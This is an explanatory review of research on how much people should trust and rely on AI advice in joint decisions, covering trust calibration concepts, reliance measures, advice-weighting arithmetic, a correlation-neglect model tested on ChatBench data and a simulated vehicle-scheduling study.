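# Optimal trust in human–AI cooperation: does team performance peak at an intermediate level?

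## What it means to say that a middle level of trust is best

When people make decisions with advice from an AI system, such as a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked, the result depends partly on how much they trust the system. With too little trust, they reject good advice, and with too much, they accept the system's mistakes. Because both errors hurt performance, people often conclude that the person and the AI do best together when trust is somewhere between the extremes. On a graph, performance would rise with trust, peak and then fall, forming an inverted U. This conclusion covers several different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

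### One decision, four outcomes

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI. The AI combined its assessments of each car's photographs and specifications into a single piece of advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants could follow or override the advice.

Trust here is an attitude, the participant's expectation that the AI will help them get the price right when they cannot be sure of it themselves. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how often they follow the AI's advice or how far they move towards it. Overtrust is more trust than the AI's performance on the task warrants, and undertrust is less. Calibrated trust matches that performance, whether it is good, bad or middling. Team performance is the result the person and the AI get together, compared with what each would get alone.

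Suppose a participant answers a two-choice question about each of 80 cars, and the AI is right about 60 of them. Here are two ways the participant could follow the AI on exactly 60 cars.

| What the participant does | Usual name | Picks the 60 cars by lot | Picks the 60 cars where the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | correct adherence | 45 | 60 |
| Follows wrong advice | detrimental adherence | 15 | 0 |
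| Overrides right advice | detrimental overriding | 15 | 0 |
| Overrides wrong advice | corrective overriding | 5 | 20 |
| Correct decisions in all | | 50 | 80 |

Reliance is the same in both columns, and the two participants might well report the same level of trust in the AI. They differ in discrimination, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

A participant who followed the advice on every car would get 60 right, ten more than the one who chose at random which advice to follow. So calibrated trust in an AI that is right three times out of four cannot simply mean following it three times out of four, unless the person has some idea of when the AI is wrong.

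Real participants fall somewhere between the two columns, and moving them towards the right-hand one is hard. Mishra and colleagues showed some of their participants the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. They had arranged the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change participants' behaviour, but seeing them agree led participants to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The display therefore increased reliance but left discrimination between right and wrong advice about the same.

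*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses the word complementarity for a team that outperforms both the humans alone and the AI alone. If the person in the example is the weaker judge, the team must get more than 60 of the 80 cars right. A person who trusts the AI completely cannot meet this standard, because the team's score will only match the AI's.

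### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of trust calibration is older than modern AI. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) go back to 1987, when Muir published a model of trust between people and machines that was meant to help calibrate users' trust in computer decision aids. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) credit Muir with the ideal of trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do.

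In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways of going wrong, though they described behaviour, whereas Muir had described trust. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to fail to monitor it. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by repeated false alarms.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, connected the attitude to the behaviour. Their examples covered both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See drew a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust is the diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust, their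 word for undertrust, below.

They also described two finer properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. It is poor when the person trusts systems of very different capability about equally. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

### Three claims under one name

The best level of trust is by definition neither too high nor too low, but it need not be in the middle of the range. Few would dispute Gonzalez and colleagues' statement that calibrated trust avoids both undertrust and overtrust, but it doesn't imply that a middle level is best. If an AI is right 99 times in 100 and the person cannot tell when it is wrong, the best level of trust is almost complete trust.

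The strong version of the claim, the fixed-level claim, is that one moderate level of trust is best whatever the AI. On Lee and See's graph, this is a flat line across the middle, which is what they mean by poor resolution, and it meets the diagonal at only one point. This counts against the claim but doesn't rule it out. Someone who can't find out how good a particular AI is might do reasonably well with a moderate default, and moderate trust might keep a person checking when higher trust would let them stop. A middle weight on the AI's advice can also be best for a purely arithmetical reason, because the errors in two estimates partly cancel when a person averages them, but that weight is different from how the person feels about the adviser.

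The matching claim is that the best level of trust matches the AI's reliability, so it is low for a poor system and high for a good one. On a plot of trust against reliability, these best levels lie along the diagonal. This claim also predicts that team performance peaks at some level of trust, and that the peak is in the middle when the AI is moderately reliable.

Because of that overlap, an experiment with a single AI cannot distinguish the fixed-level claim from the matching claim. The test needs several AIs of different reliability. Performance should peak at the same intermediate level of trust for all of them if the fixed-level claim is right, and at a level that depends on each AI's reliability if the matching claim is right. A correlation between trust and performance is even weaker evidence. Gonzalez and colleagues report that trust correlates positively with team performance, which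 could mean that more trust is always better, or only that most of the people in those studies trusted too little, in the range where performance still rises with trust.

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, have designed nearly the right kind of experiment and published the plan before any results. About 100 players will sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt alongside an automated agent called Otto, and can hand over as much of the work as they like at any time. Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and the players rate their trust in Otto and in themselves. A practice round sets the belt's speed so that each player alone would sort 80% of the pieces, which removes much of the difference in skill. If scores peaked at the same trust rating in all three rounds, that would favour the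 fixed-level claim. The one gap in the design is that Otto sometimes sorts pieces too late but never wrongly, so players have no bad decisions to catch.

The discrimination claim is that performance depends on whether people follow the AI in the right cases, and that their average level of trust matters little. It applies Lee and See's idea of specificity to single decisions. To support it, researchers would need to show that performance varies with discrimination among people who rely on the AI equally often, and that changes in average trust make little difference when discrimination stays the same. They would have to count how often people accept correct output as well as how often they reject errors, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise says that a test of catching AI errors must also test whether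 people leave correct output alone.

This claim seems to play down the average level too much. In the used-car example, the participant who picked at random would have gained ten correct answers by following the AI every time. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can improve only by changing how often they follow it. Someone who can tell perfectly doesn't need to set that amount separately, because they end up following the AI exactly as often as it is right. From the outside, they look like someone who has matched their reliance to the AI's reliability, which is why the matching claim and the discrimination claim are so easy to confuse.

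### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. Researchers in 16 studies used the same questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues, while some others used a single question of their own.

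No point on a seven-point scale in a trust questionnaire corresponds to an AI that is right 75% of the time. If people who answered "4" perform best, a researcher knows that performance peaks at the middle of the scale, but not whether those people trusted the AI too much, too little or about right.

Most researchers avoid the problem by comparing trust across systems. If people trust a 90% reliable system more than a 60% reliable one, the researchers count that as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people could overtrust both systems and still rank them correctly. Some studies correlate trust with reliability instead, which is better, but a person whose trust changes too much with reliability can also score well. In several of the eighteen papers that measured reliance, the researchers calculated the ideal behaviour and recorded how far people departed from it. Jensen and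 colleagues, for example, had participants search images for dangerous vehicles and let them delegate images to an automated aid. The researchers could calculate from the aid's reliability how many images a participant should delegate, so delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust.

Other behavioural measures need no ideal. The crudest is the rate of agreement between the person's answer and the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that agreement alone does not reveal whether the advice had any influence, because the person may have held the same view already. Many researchers therefore collect an answer before the advice and another after it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of this kind. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first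 answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, or advice weight, applies to numerical estimates:

advice weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first values a car at $10,000, then gets an estimate of $14,000 from the AI and settles on $11,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.25.

Both measures record how much people rely on the AI, but not how well they do so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring this with two scores, which count only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. The first score is how often people switch when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. The second is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. A person who always follows the AI gets 100% on the first score and 0% on the second, which makes blind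 reliance easy to detect.

So far, few studies have measured this quality. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 papers that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. The most direct evidence on the discrimination claim is therefore limited, especially for the professionals whose reliance on AI probably matters most.

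People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it for ordinary reasons. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find the effort greater than the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also influence what people do. Wischnewski and colleagues add that a person may delegate simply to have less work. Raees and Papangelis note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. In a 1994 study that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The users' confidence came closer to the system's real reliability, but their willingness to take its advice hardly changed.

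People whose general attitudes suggest careless reliance on automation can even be better at detecting its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency, or how readily someone trusts automation, detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. People with a low score detected 18.7%.

Differing definitions of trust add to the confusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, an idea that comes from research on trust between people. Willingness is closer to action than an attitude is. Lee and See deliberately defined trust as an attitude, because a definition that includes the intention to act mixes up the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence.

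### What "team" and "trust" refer to

Published studies also differ in who works with the AI, and the word "team" does not identify the arrangement. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human–AI teaming in full to see who was working with whom. In 27 of them, one person worked with one AI, yet 14 of those 27 described their outcomes in terms such as teamwork, collaboration or coordination. In another 23, several people worked as peers with an AI, and 20 of these used the same kind of language. Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers for variety, so the counts don't show how common each arrangement is in the field.

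For example, they contrast two medical studies. In one, endoscopists looked at videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive-care teams, and had to speak up to one another as well as deal with the machine. An endoscopist's trust in the AI can be too high or too low for the AI's accuracy. In the intensive-care team, the outcome also depends on whether a nurse will contradict a physician.

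The meaning of "trust" also varies. Shi and colleagues note that it can refer to trust in the AI, the human teammates, the mixed team, or the organisation that uses the system. Only the AI has a reliability that an experimenter can set at, say, 75% and compare with a person's trust, so the matching claim is clearest for one person working with one AI. When several people are involved, it also matters who sees the AI's output, because trust can spread between colleagues. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who saw it.

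*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human teams that answered questions with AI help and found that middling teams struck the best balance between under-reliance and over-reliance. Strong teams relied on the AI too little, and weak teams relied on it too much. "Middling" therefore appears to describe how good the teams were at answering questions, not how much they trusted the AI, so the finding may not directly support a middle level of trust.

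## Why accuracy can peak at a middle weight on the AI

Whether a person should rely moderately on an AI is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the answer depends on how they use its advice. They can choose which cases to leave to the AI, average its estimate with their own, or add its evidence to what they already know. Accuracy sometimes peaks at an intermediate level of reliance and sometimes at one extreme, and improving the AI can move the peak. These calculations concern reliance, so a person's attitude to the AI matters here only if it changes how much weight its output gets in the decision.

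### Following the AI at random

Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases and an AI on 80%. The person adopts the AI's answer on a share f of the cases and gives their own answer on the rest, with no idea which cases suit the AI better. Their accuracy is

accuracy = 0.80f + 0.70(1 − f) = 0.70 + 0.10f

This rises in a straight line from 0.70 to 0.80 because each extra case left to the AI adds the same amount on average, so the best policy is to follow the AI every time. If the AI were right on only 60% of cases, the line would be 0.70 − 0.10f, and the best policy would be to ignore the AI.

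Someone who doesn't know which of these two AIs they have can hedge by relying on it moderately. Following it half the time gives 0.75 with the good AI and 0.65 with the bad one, which avoids the worst outcome of 0.60. This makes accuracy less variable than always following the AI, but it doesn't improve the average if the two AIs are equally likely, because the expected accuracy is then 0.70 at every value of f.

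### Following it where it is likely to be right

Now suppose the AI's chance of being right ranges evenly from 50% on the hardest cases to 100% on the easiest, averaging 75%. The person has a 70% chance of being right on every case and can tell how likely the AI is to be right on each. They do best by following the AI wherever its chance is above 70%, which is 60% of the cases. The AI is right 85% of the time on those cases, so overall accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. Always following the AI gives 75%, and never following it gives 70%.

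The whole curve is easy to find. A person who follows the AI on its best share f of cases finds it right on an average of 1 − 0.25f of them, so

accuracy = f(1 − 0.25f) + 0.70(1 − f) = 0.70 + 0.30f − 0.25f²

The squared term makes accuracy follow an inverted U that peaks when the person hands over 60% of cases (f = 0.6). The person first hands over the cases where the AI is almost certain to be right, and each later case adds less accuracy. Past 60%, the person is handing over cases they would judge better than the AI.

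| Share of cases followed | Accuracy, choosing the AI's best cases | Accuracy, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 30% | 0.768 | 0.715 |
| 60% | 0.790 | 0.730 |
| 80% | 0.780 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Real people discriminate less well than this. Suppose a person can recognise the AI's better cases only half the time, and otherwise follows it at random at the same overall rate. Their accuracy is then halfway between the two columns and peaks at 0.761, when f = 0.7. If they can recognise those cases only a fifth of the time, accuracy peaks at f = 1, so they should always follow the AI. When the AI is the better judge on average, people who are worse at spotting its mistakes should therefore follow it more often, even though they will accept more of them.

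As in the used-car example, how often a person follows the AI is a poor guide to how well they will do. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the limits for two-choice questions. If the AI is right on 66.7% of cases and the person follows it on 66.7%, the team's accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. Plotted against how often the person follows the AI, the highest possible accuracy forms an inverted V. It peaks at 100% when the person follows the AI exactly as often as it is right, and falls by one percentage point for every percentage point above or below that rate.

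In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) use the same arithmetic to warn that an explanation or other aid can raise accuracy just by getting people to follow a good AI more often, without helping them spot its errors. Two aids can also produce the same accuracy when one makes people override the AI more and the other less, so a researcher who measures only accuracy would miss the difference.

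### Separating the two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected score. They compare the benchmark's score with the best score this decision-maker could get if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the person's shortfall from the benchmark is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

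In the example above, consider someone who follows the AI on a random 80% of cases and gets 0.74. The best possible score is 0.79, and the best possible score at 80% reliance is 0.78. Their reliance loss is one percentage point and their discrimination loss is four. (Guo and colleagues count reliance only over cases where the two answers differ, and divide both losses by what the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of the person and the AI. The example skips both steps to keep the numbers simple.)

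Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more than they should have, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was why explanations hadn't helped. But Guo and colleagues found that the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss, so following the AI less often would have helped little unless participants had also chosen better when to follow it.

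The other two experiments showed different patterns. Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at the task than they were. The ideal decision-maker scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the AI, so the peak was close to full reliance. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

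The main analysis probably overstates the discrimination loss, because it computed the ideal decision-maker's score from the same observations it was judging, which makes the ideal look better than it could be in practice. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cruder, more conservative benchmark and report that their conclusions held.

### Averaging two estimates

When the answer is a number, such as a price or a forecast, the person can choose a value between their own estimate and the AI's. Accuracy can then peak at a middle weight on the AI, even if the person uses the same weight in every case.

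Let w be the advice weight, so that the final estimate is (1 − w) times the person's plus w times the AI's. Suppose neither tends to be too high or too low, their errors have typical sizes (standard deviations) σh for the person and σa for the AI, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The mean squared error of the final estimate is

MSE(w) = (1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

Collecting the powers of w gives

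MSE(w) = σh² − 2w(σh² − ρσhσa) + w²(σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

The last bracket is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the errors are always identical, so the curve is a parabola that opens upwards. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight:

w* = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

The table shows the typical error of the combined estimate when the person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5.

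| Advice weight | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the AI) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 (adopt the AI's estimate) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With independent errors, w* is 0.8. The person is much less accurate than the AI, but their errors sometimes cancel the AI's, so giving them a fifth of the weight improves the result. Any weight on the AI between 0.6 and 1 beats using the AI alone. A simple average is less accurate than the AI alone, though far more accurate than the person alone.

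With a correlation of 0.5, w* is exactly 1, so accuracy no longer peaks at a middle weight. In general, the more accurate of the two should get all the weight once the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 5/10 here. Above that ratio, the formula gives the AI a weight greater than 1, so the person should start from the AI's estimate and move further away from their own. A middle peak is therefore most likely when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If they are equally accurate, w* is 0.5 at any correlation below 1, though averaging helps less as the correlation rises.

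The right weight also depends on how the person's estimate is used afterwards. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) works out a case in which the person moves towards the AI's answer and an organisation then averages the result equally with that same answer, so the AI counts twice. With the errors above and no correlation, the person should give the AI a weight of 0.6, which the averaging raises to a total of 0.8. If the person chose 0.8, the right weight for an individual working alone, the total would be 0.9.

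*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but only 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Putting these figures into the formula gives a best weight on the AI of more than 1 on ForecastBench and about 0.21 on the survey experiments, where the human forecasts were more accurate. These weights are rough because the formula assumes that neither forecaster is systematically biased, and the human forecasts clearly were. Correcting the human forecasts statistically halved their squared error on the survey experiments, from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding GPT-5's forecasts by a cautious rule then reduced the error only to 0.0051, and adding them on ForecastBench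 made no visible difference.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors more useful by changing its instructions. Asking it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments. Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, only the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation negative.

Their main result covers the usual situation, in which people don't know how good the AI is. Someone who knows all the quantities in the formula can benefit from almost any AI that adds information. Someone who knows only that the AI's answers track the truth to at least some minimum degree can be sure of benefiting if the AI's errors and their own are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the correlation is positive, that minimum has to be high enough, or the person's own estimate noisy enough,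 to outweigh it. Otherwise no positive weight is guaranteed to help. The correlations they measured were positive, which weakens the case for a moderate weight as an all-purpose default.

### Combining evidence for a yes-or-no decision

The evidence behind a yes-or-no answer can be added up, even though the answer itself can't be averaged. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this with a trust parameter. Their model gives the clearest theoretical case for trusting an AI less than fully.

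The model starts with a pool of cues, each a noisy hint about whether the answer is yes or no. The person has some of the cues and the AI has some. Each adds up its own cues on a scale where independent pieces of evidence simply add (the logarithm of the odds). Four quantities then determine how well the team does:

- Capability, τH for the person and τA for the AI, is the number of cues each has, multiplied by how informative a cue is. Someone with capability τ who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
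- Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
- Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is how much of that overlap the person allows for. At 0 they treat the AI's evidence as entirely new.
- Trust, β, multiplies the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence. At 1 there is no discount.

The person answers yes if wH times their own total plus wA times the AI's total is positive, with weights

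wH = (τH − τAαλ) / (τH − τAα²λ²)

wA = β × τH(1 − αλ) / (τH − τAα²λ²)

Kong and colleagues call β trust, but it describes how much the AI's evidence counts in the decision, so it is closer to reliance than to an attitude. It also differs from an advice weight, because β = 0 means ignoring the AI, β = 1 means the person with no awareness gives both totals equal weight, and adopting the AI's answer outright would need an infinite β.

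A person with no awareness has weights of 1 and β, which means that they double-count shared evidence. Kong and colleagues call this correlation neglect. The chance that such a person is right is

Φ( (τH + βτA) / √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA)) )

The term with λ is the penalty for double-counting. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best level of trust for this person:

β* = τH(1 − λ) / (τH − τAλ)

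For example, if τH = 1, τA = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the best β is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. These values could describe a person with ten cues and an AI with five, four of which the person already has.

| Trust (β) | Weight on the person's six private cues | Weight on the four shared cues | Weight on the AI's one new cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.760 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.763 |
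| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.758 |

At β = 0 the person ignores the new cue, and at β = 1 they use it fully but count the four shared cues twice. A β of 1/3 is the best compromise, and it leads to the same yes-or-no decisions a perfect reasoner would make from the two totals, because only the ratio of the weights affects the decision. The person would still be too confident, because they would treat their evidence as about 13% stronger than it is.

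This peak is very flat. The best trust level is about a third of a percentage point more accurate than ignoring the AI, and full trust is only about half a point less accurate than the best level. An experiment would need a huge number of decisions to detect such small differences. A person who could pick out the one new cue and add only that to their own ten would be right with probability 0.771, so recognising what is new in the AI's advice raises accuracy about three times as much as choosing the best β.

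### When the team beats both of its members

Kong and colleagues use the model to map out who should decide. Besides the region of complementarity, there is an impairment region, where the person does best without the AI, and an automation region, where the AI does best without the person. For someone who double-counts, with the overlap of 0.8 and the capability of 1 from the example, the boundaries fall at these levels of AI capability:

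| Trust (β) | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | none | below 1.09 | above 1.09 |
| 1 | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.16 | above 1.16 |
| 2 | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.20 | above 1.20 |

Lower trust removes the impairment region, because a weak AI with mostly redundant evidence can't do much harm to someone who discounts it. But lower trust also makes automation begin earlier, because the same person makes less use of a strong AI's evidence.

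A more capable AI can make the team less accurate. With β = 1 in the example, accuracy falls from 0.760 with a useless AI to about 0.754 as the AI's capability rises to 0.23, because each cue the AI gains is usually one the person will count twice. Accuracy then rises, and it exceeds that of the person alone once the AI's capability passes 0.60.

However, the formula for β* favors undertrust (a value below 1) only if the AI is less capable than the person. The best β is 1 if they are equally capable and above 1 if the AI is more capable. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that once the AI is at least as capable as the person, trusting it less than fully never improves accuracy, including for people who partly allow for the overlap.

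They also divide a person's shortfall into a loss from misjudging the overlap and a loss from undertrust, and relate these to Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss and reliance loss. When the AI is weak, the loss from undertrust can be negative. In the example, double-counting lowers accuracy by 0.56 percentage points at full trust, and lowering β to 1/3 recovers all of it.

An earlier model by much of the same group had no trust parameter. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly, so assistance harms the person's performance when the penalty exceeds the value. They conclude that if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't, the AI alone will eventually outperform the assisted person wherever the two share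 some evidence. The same result holds in the later model at any fixed level of trust.

### What people did in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated their model from data that Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected for *ChatBench*. Workers recruited on the platform Prolific answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. Each worker could chat with an unnamed "AI Chatbot", which was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. In one version of the study, workers answered each question on their own before they used the chatbot.

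Kong and colleagues used that version and kept the conversations in which the AI recommended a definite answer. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers on 389 questions. Accuracy rose from 61.2% before the conversation to 82.4% after it.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI's own recommendation | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker right, AI wrong | 51 cases | 74 cases |
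| Worker wrong, AI right | 89 cases | 66 cases |
| Effect of the simulated rule | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

Workers using GPT-4o would have done better by accepting its recommendation every time, which puts them in the automation region. For Llama-3.1-8b, the difference between the team and the AI was too small to distinguish from chance. Each AI was scored on the recommendation it gave in the actual conversation, so how the worker asked could have affected the score.

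The estimate of β was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), which means workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight that is correct under the model. A second method gave 0.254, and other analysis choices moved the estimate between 0.22 and 0.37, so the conclusion that workers gave the AI too little weight is fairly stable within the model. This would fit the wider evidence that people underweight advice.

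But calling all of this undertrust seems too strong. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got the same question right in about 50 separate attempts. For 62% of the observations, the AI was right every time or wrong every time, and the analysis treated those as near certainty. The workers saw only one conversation with a chatbot they knew nothing about, so some of the discount may have been a reasonable response to not knowing how reliable it was.

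The simulated rule has the same advantage over the workers. Whenever a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, the rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose to 87.7%. Always accepting GPT-4o's recommendation still scored slightly higher, so the best level of reliance for this pairing was close to the maximum.

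With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which a rule based on two numbers could not do. That would be the kind of discrimination that produces a middle peak, and it mattered more with the weaker AI, which made more mistakes.

ChatBench doesn't test the model's most interesting prediction, that undertrust can protect people who double-count, so that prediction remains theoretical. Both AIs were more accurate than the unaided workers, so in the model undertrust could only hurt. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of the overlap were also small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, whereas at a β of 0.285 impairment begins only at an overlap of about 0.86. The data also barely constrain awareness (α), which one method estimated at 0.315 and the other at 1,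 so it's unclear whether these workers double-counted much at all.

### What stronger AI does to the peak

Both models date from 2024, and the best systems in late 2026 are far more capable. The theory gives some idea of what to expect from these newer systems. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, the overlap is 0.1, and the person ignores the overlap. If they keep a β of 0.285, the AI alone overtakes the team once it is right more than about 76% of the time. With β = 1, the team stays ahead until the AI reaches about 90%. With the best possible β, the team stays ahead until the AI reaches about 95%, when the person has no evidence that the AI lacks.

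As the AI becomes more accurate, the best β rises, reaching about 2.2 when the AI is right 90% of the time, so the peak moves steadily towards adopting the AI's answer. The benefit of finding the best β also shrinks, and at that accuracy even a person who used it would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point.

These figures assume that people don't change how much they follow AI as it improves. In ChatBench they apparently didn't, since workers responded in almost the same way to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b when the pattern of right and wrong answers was the same. But nobody had told them which model they were using, and people who know they have a much better AI may well follow it more.

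The figures also assume a fixed overlap. In Kong and colleagues' model, the expected overlap doesn't change when an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool. It depends only on how much of the pool the person knows. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack, which would lower the overlap and make the team more accurate even if the AI were no better.

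## Experiments that raised or lowered people's trust and measured the result

Experimenters can test whether changing someone's trust in an AI changes how well they do with it by randomly assigning people to conditions that raise or lower their trust. The arithmetic of reliance can't answer this question. Comparing people who already trust the AI to different degrees can't settle it either, even when a survey finds an inverted U, because people also lose trust in a system they see performing badly. Robots can influence trust through their own actions, but it is simpler to use words, such as showing people comments from earlier users or telling them to be sceptical.

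### A scheduler that needed help

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) studied operators who each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles, three for searching and one that carried weapons. In a 20-minute mission, the vehicles had to find and track ten hidden targets and destroy the hostile ones once the operator approved. An automatic scheduler assigned tasks to the vehicles. The operator could request a new schedule at any time and create search tasks for neglected parts of the map. The main measure of performance was the share of the area searched at least once by the end of the mission.

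The scheduler was mediocre at covering the area. In one test mission, an operator who accepted every schedule and never created a search task covered 56.2% of the area. In an earlier experiment, thirty operators who were free to intervene averaged 61.7%, and their most successful missions averaged 76.6%. Trusting this scheduler completely therefore meant losing coverage that people could add by intervening.

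### How Clare's model produces a middle peak

Clare built a computer model of how trust and performance affect each other during a mission. It works as a loop:

1. The operator compares how well the system seems to be doing with how well they expected it to do. The performance gap is (expected − perceived) / expected.
2. A larger gap makes the scheduler look less capable, and the operator's trust gradually moves towards that opinion.
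3. Lower trust leads the operator to create more search tasks, from about two every two minutes at full trust to about seven at zero trust.
4. More search tasks speed up the search, which narrows the gap again. But they also take time. Once the operator is busy for more than 70% of the mission, their contribution shrinks quickly, and at 100% it is zero.

Expectations also drift towards whatever performance the operator sees, so someone who gets used to a slow search stops worrying about it.

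The model divides the map into 4,150 cells and calculates how many new ones the vehicles search each second:

search rate = share of cells still unsearched × (2.9 + h)

Here 2.9 is the scheduler's own speed and h is the operator's contribution, which ranges from −1 to +2. If h stays constant, the share of the area covered after t seconds is 1 − exp(−(2.9 + h)t / 4150). After 20 minutes, this is 57% if the operator contributes nothing, close to what the obedient operator achieved, and 76% if the operator contributes the maximum, close to what the best missions achieved.

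Clare varied the simulated operator's initial trust from 0 to 100% and held everything else in the model constant. Performance peaked at an initial trust of about 25% to 50%. Operators who started with more trust than that left the scheduler alone too much, while those who started with less intervened so often that they became overloaded.

Clare adds that the 25–50% trust range has no practical meaning in itself, since nobody can set a person's trust to 40%. The corresponding intervention rate, 3.5 to 5.5 interventions every two minutes, is more useful to a designer.

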